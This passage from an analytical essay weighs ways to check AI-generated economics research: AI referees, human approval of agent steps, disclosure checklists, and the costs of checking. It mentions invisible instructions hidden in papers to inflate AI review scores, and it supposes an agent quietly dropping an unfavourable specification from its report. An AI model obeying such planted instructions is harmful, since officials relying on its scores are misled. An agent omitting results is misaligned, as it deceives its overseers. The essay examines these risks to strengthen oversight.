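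AI ratings can also resemble those of experts. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 60 economics and social science working papers with those of paid reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. On overall quality, the model agreed with a human reviewer at least as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other. This is a modest standard, because human reviewers disagree a lot. The model also avoided very high and very low ratings, and it sometimes missed problems that the experts had raised.

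AI referees may be especially poor at judging automated research. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), they gave higher scores to AI-written computer science papers than to comparable human ones. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs where the AI referees had most strongly favoured the AI paper, and preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the AI paper in 33%. Human readers might not show the same preference across all the papers, because only these extreme cases were checked. A summary by IZA, a labour economics research institute, reports that AI referees of economics papers also struggled to tell genuine top-tier work from good AI-generated papers.

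Someone could deliberately manipulate an AI referee. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a simulation in which invisible instructions in a paper's text raised its review scores. An interest group could hide such instructions in a report that it expects officials to feed into a language model. Officials could remove some of these instructions by first converting the report to plain visible text, but this would not protect against a paper that an AI system had repeatedly revised until AI referees scored it highly.

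### Putting people in charge of key decisions

Checks can also take place while an agent is still working. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this with two versions of HLER, a system that divides economic research among several agents. Both versions used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the supervised version, conventional software prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying cause and effect, and the decision to publish. In the other version, the model wrote its own code for the data and estimates and proceeded without approval.

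Three experts evaluated 100 runs of each version. They found a critical failure, such as an impossible research question or a conclusion that contradicted the estimates, in 72 of the unsupervised runs and 16 of the supervised ones. The difference was largest for a little-studied set of Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty, where the failure rates were 88% without supervision and 16% with it. Government records may be similarly unfamiliar to a language model, so supervision could be particularly useful for a ministry that analyses its own files.

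A further 80 runs suggested that the conventional software and the human approvals each helped. Most of the remaining problems were in separating cause from coincidence, which matters most for policy. The strategy for doing this was still not credible in 35% of the supervised runs, compared with 69% of the unsupervised ones. So although 16% of supervised runs counted as failures, an official could not rely on the findings of all the rest. Supervisors could also stop a run that had a serious defect, so part of the improvement may come from blocking bad papers.

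Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the supervisors spent on their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether people could keep up with a large volume of papers. If each of the three decisions took an hour, supervising a dozen papers a day would take 36 hours of expert time, the work of four or five full-time staff. Tired or hurried supervisors might also approve work that those in the experiment would have stopped.

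### Reporting what the agent did

Checking is easier when a paper explains how its authors used AI. *ACORN* (Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) proposes a checklist of 17 core and five optional items. It covers which agents the researchers used, what instructions they gave, who made each decision, how they verified the output and how others can reproduce it. An earlier checklist, GUIDE-LLM, covers language models in behavioural and social science but not agents that carry out research.

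The agent drafts the answers from the project's history, and the researchers correct and approve them. This takes a few minutes, so researchers are more likely to complete the form. But an agent that dropped an unfavourable specification without reporting it might also leave it out of the form, and a researcher who wanted it dropped would have no reason to add it. The session log would be better evidence, and a ministry could ask for both.

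Gao and Xiao suggest that authors should also list the important alternatives they rejected, with a short reason for each. In their ten papers, the choices that authors openly discussed often held up, but authors usually did not mention the most damaging choices.

Journals cannot force an interest group to complete a checklist, and authors often fail to report AI use even where publishers require it. Government departments have more power over research they pay for, because they can make the checklist, the code and the log a condition of the contract.

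### What a check costs

Most of these checks are cheap, but they still cost more than producing a study.

| Task | Approximate cost in AI fees |
|---|---|
| Writing an economics paper with HLER | $0.80 to $1.50 |
| One analysis by Miao and colleagues' agents | $1.68 |
| AI referee report from OpenAIReview, an open-source tool | $4 |
| Multiverse analysis of one paper | $28 to $96, median $56 |
| Comparison set for m-values on one question | $100 |

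At the median price, a multiverse analysis costs about 33 times as much as one of the analyses it might check. Checking all of Project APE's output this way would cost about $670 a day, or nearly $250,000 a year. But a government only has to check the studies it plans to use. Running the method on the four projects that the Low Pay Commission commissioned for 2025 would cost about $224.

The m-value's cost per paper also falls with use, since one comparison set serves every paper that studies the same question with the same data. After 60 papers, it is about the cost of one analysis. The m-value therefore suits large numbers of near-identical studies of a popular dataset, but is poorly suited to a single evaluation of one city's rent policy.

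These prices omit human labour, so they can't show whether the cost of checking has fallen faster than the cost of writing, which is the condition that matters in Kuhle's model. Somebody still has to approve the list of specifications, read the report and judge whether a fragile result is good enough for the decision at hand. Checkers also need the data and code, which an interest group can refuse to share. A ministry could respond to a refusal by giving the study less weight.

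### Who pays, and who hears about it

The people best placed to check a paper are often not the ones who benefit from the check. Authors could test their own papers before submission, but they may be tempted to hide any problems they find. Journals could run the checks, but their rules on AI differ. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees use AI to draft reports, while Elsevier, which publishes the *Journal of Financial Economics*, forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to AI tools. Policy reports and working papers often do not go through a journal. The Unjournal reviews working papers, but it depends on grants from charitable funds.

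Even good reviews don't always lead to corrections. Klotzbücher and colleagues report that The Unjournal tracked what happened after 57 evaluations. Authors wrote formal responses for 16 papers, and at least five papers showed clear evidence of substantial revision. Another seven authors said they planned to update their papers. Some of the rest may have needed no changes, but an official who downloads a working paper can't assume that its authors have dealt with the criticism.

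Nobody appears to have tested whether automated checks reach officials before they decide. Speed shouldn't be the main obstacle, since a multiverse analysis took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. A body with a yearly cycle, such as the Low Pay Commission, could easily fit that in. Giving authors a fair chance to answer would add days or weeks, which a minister facing an urgent decision may not have. The results would also have to appear where officials look. Local officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment paid little attention to successful replications, so labelling a study as reproduced might not influence them much.

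For now, some of the most useful results are unavailable outside the research team. Gao and Xiao kept the names of their ten papers and the full reports confidential to avoid harming the authors' reputations while the method is still new. An official who relies on Paper E therefore cannot find out that 78% of the alternative specifications point in the opposite direction.
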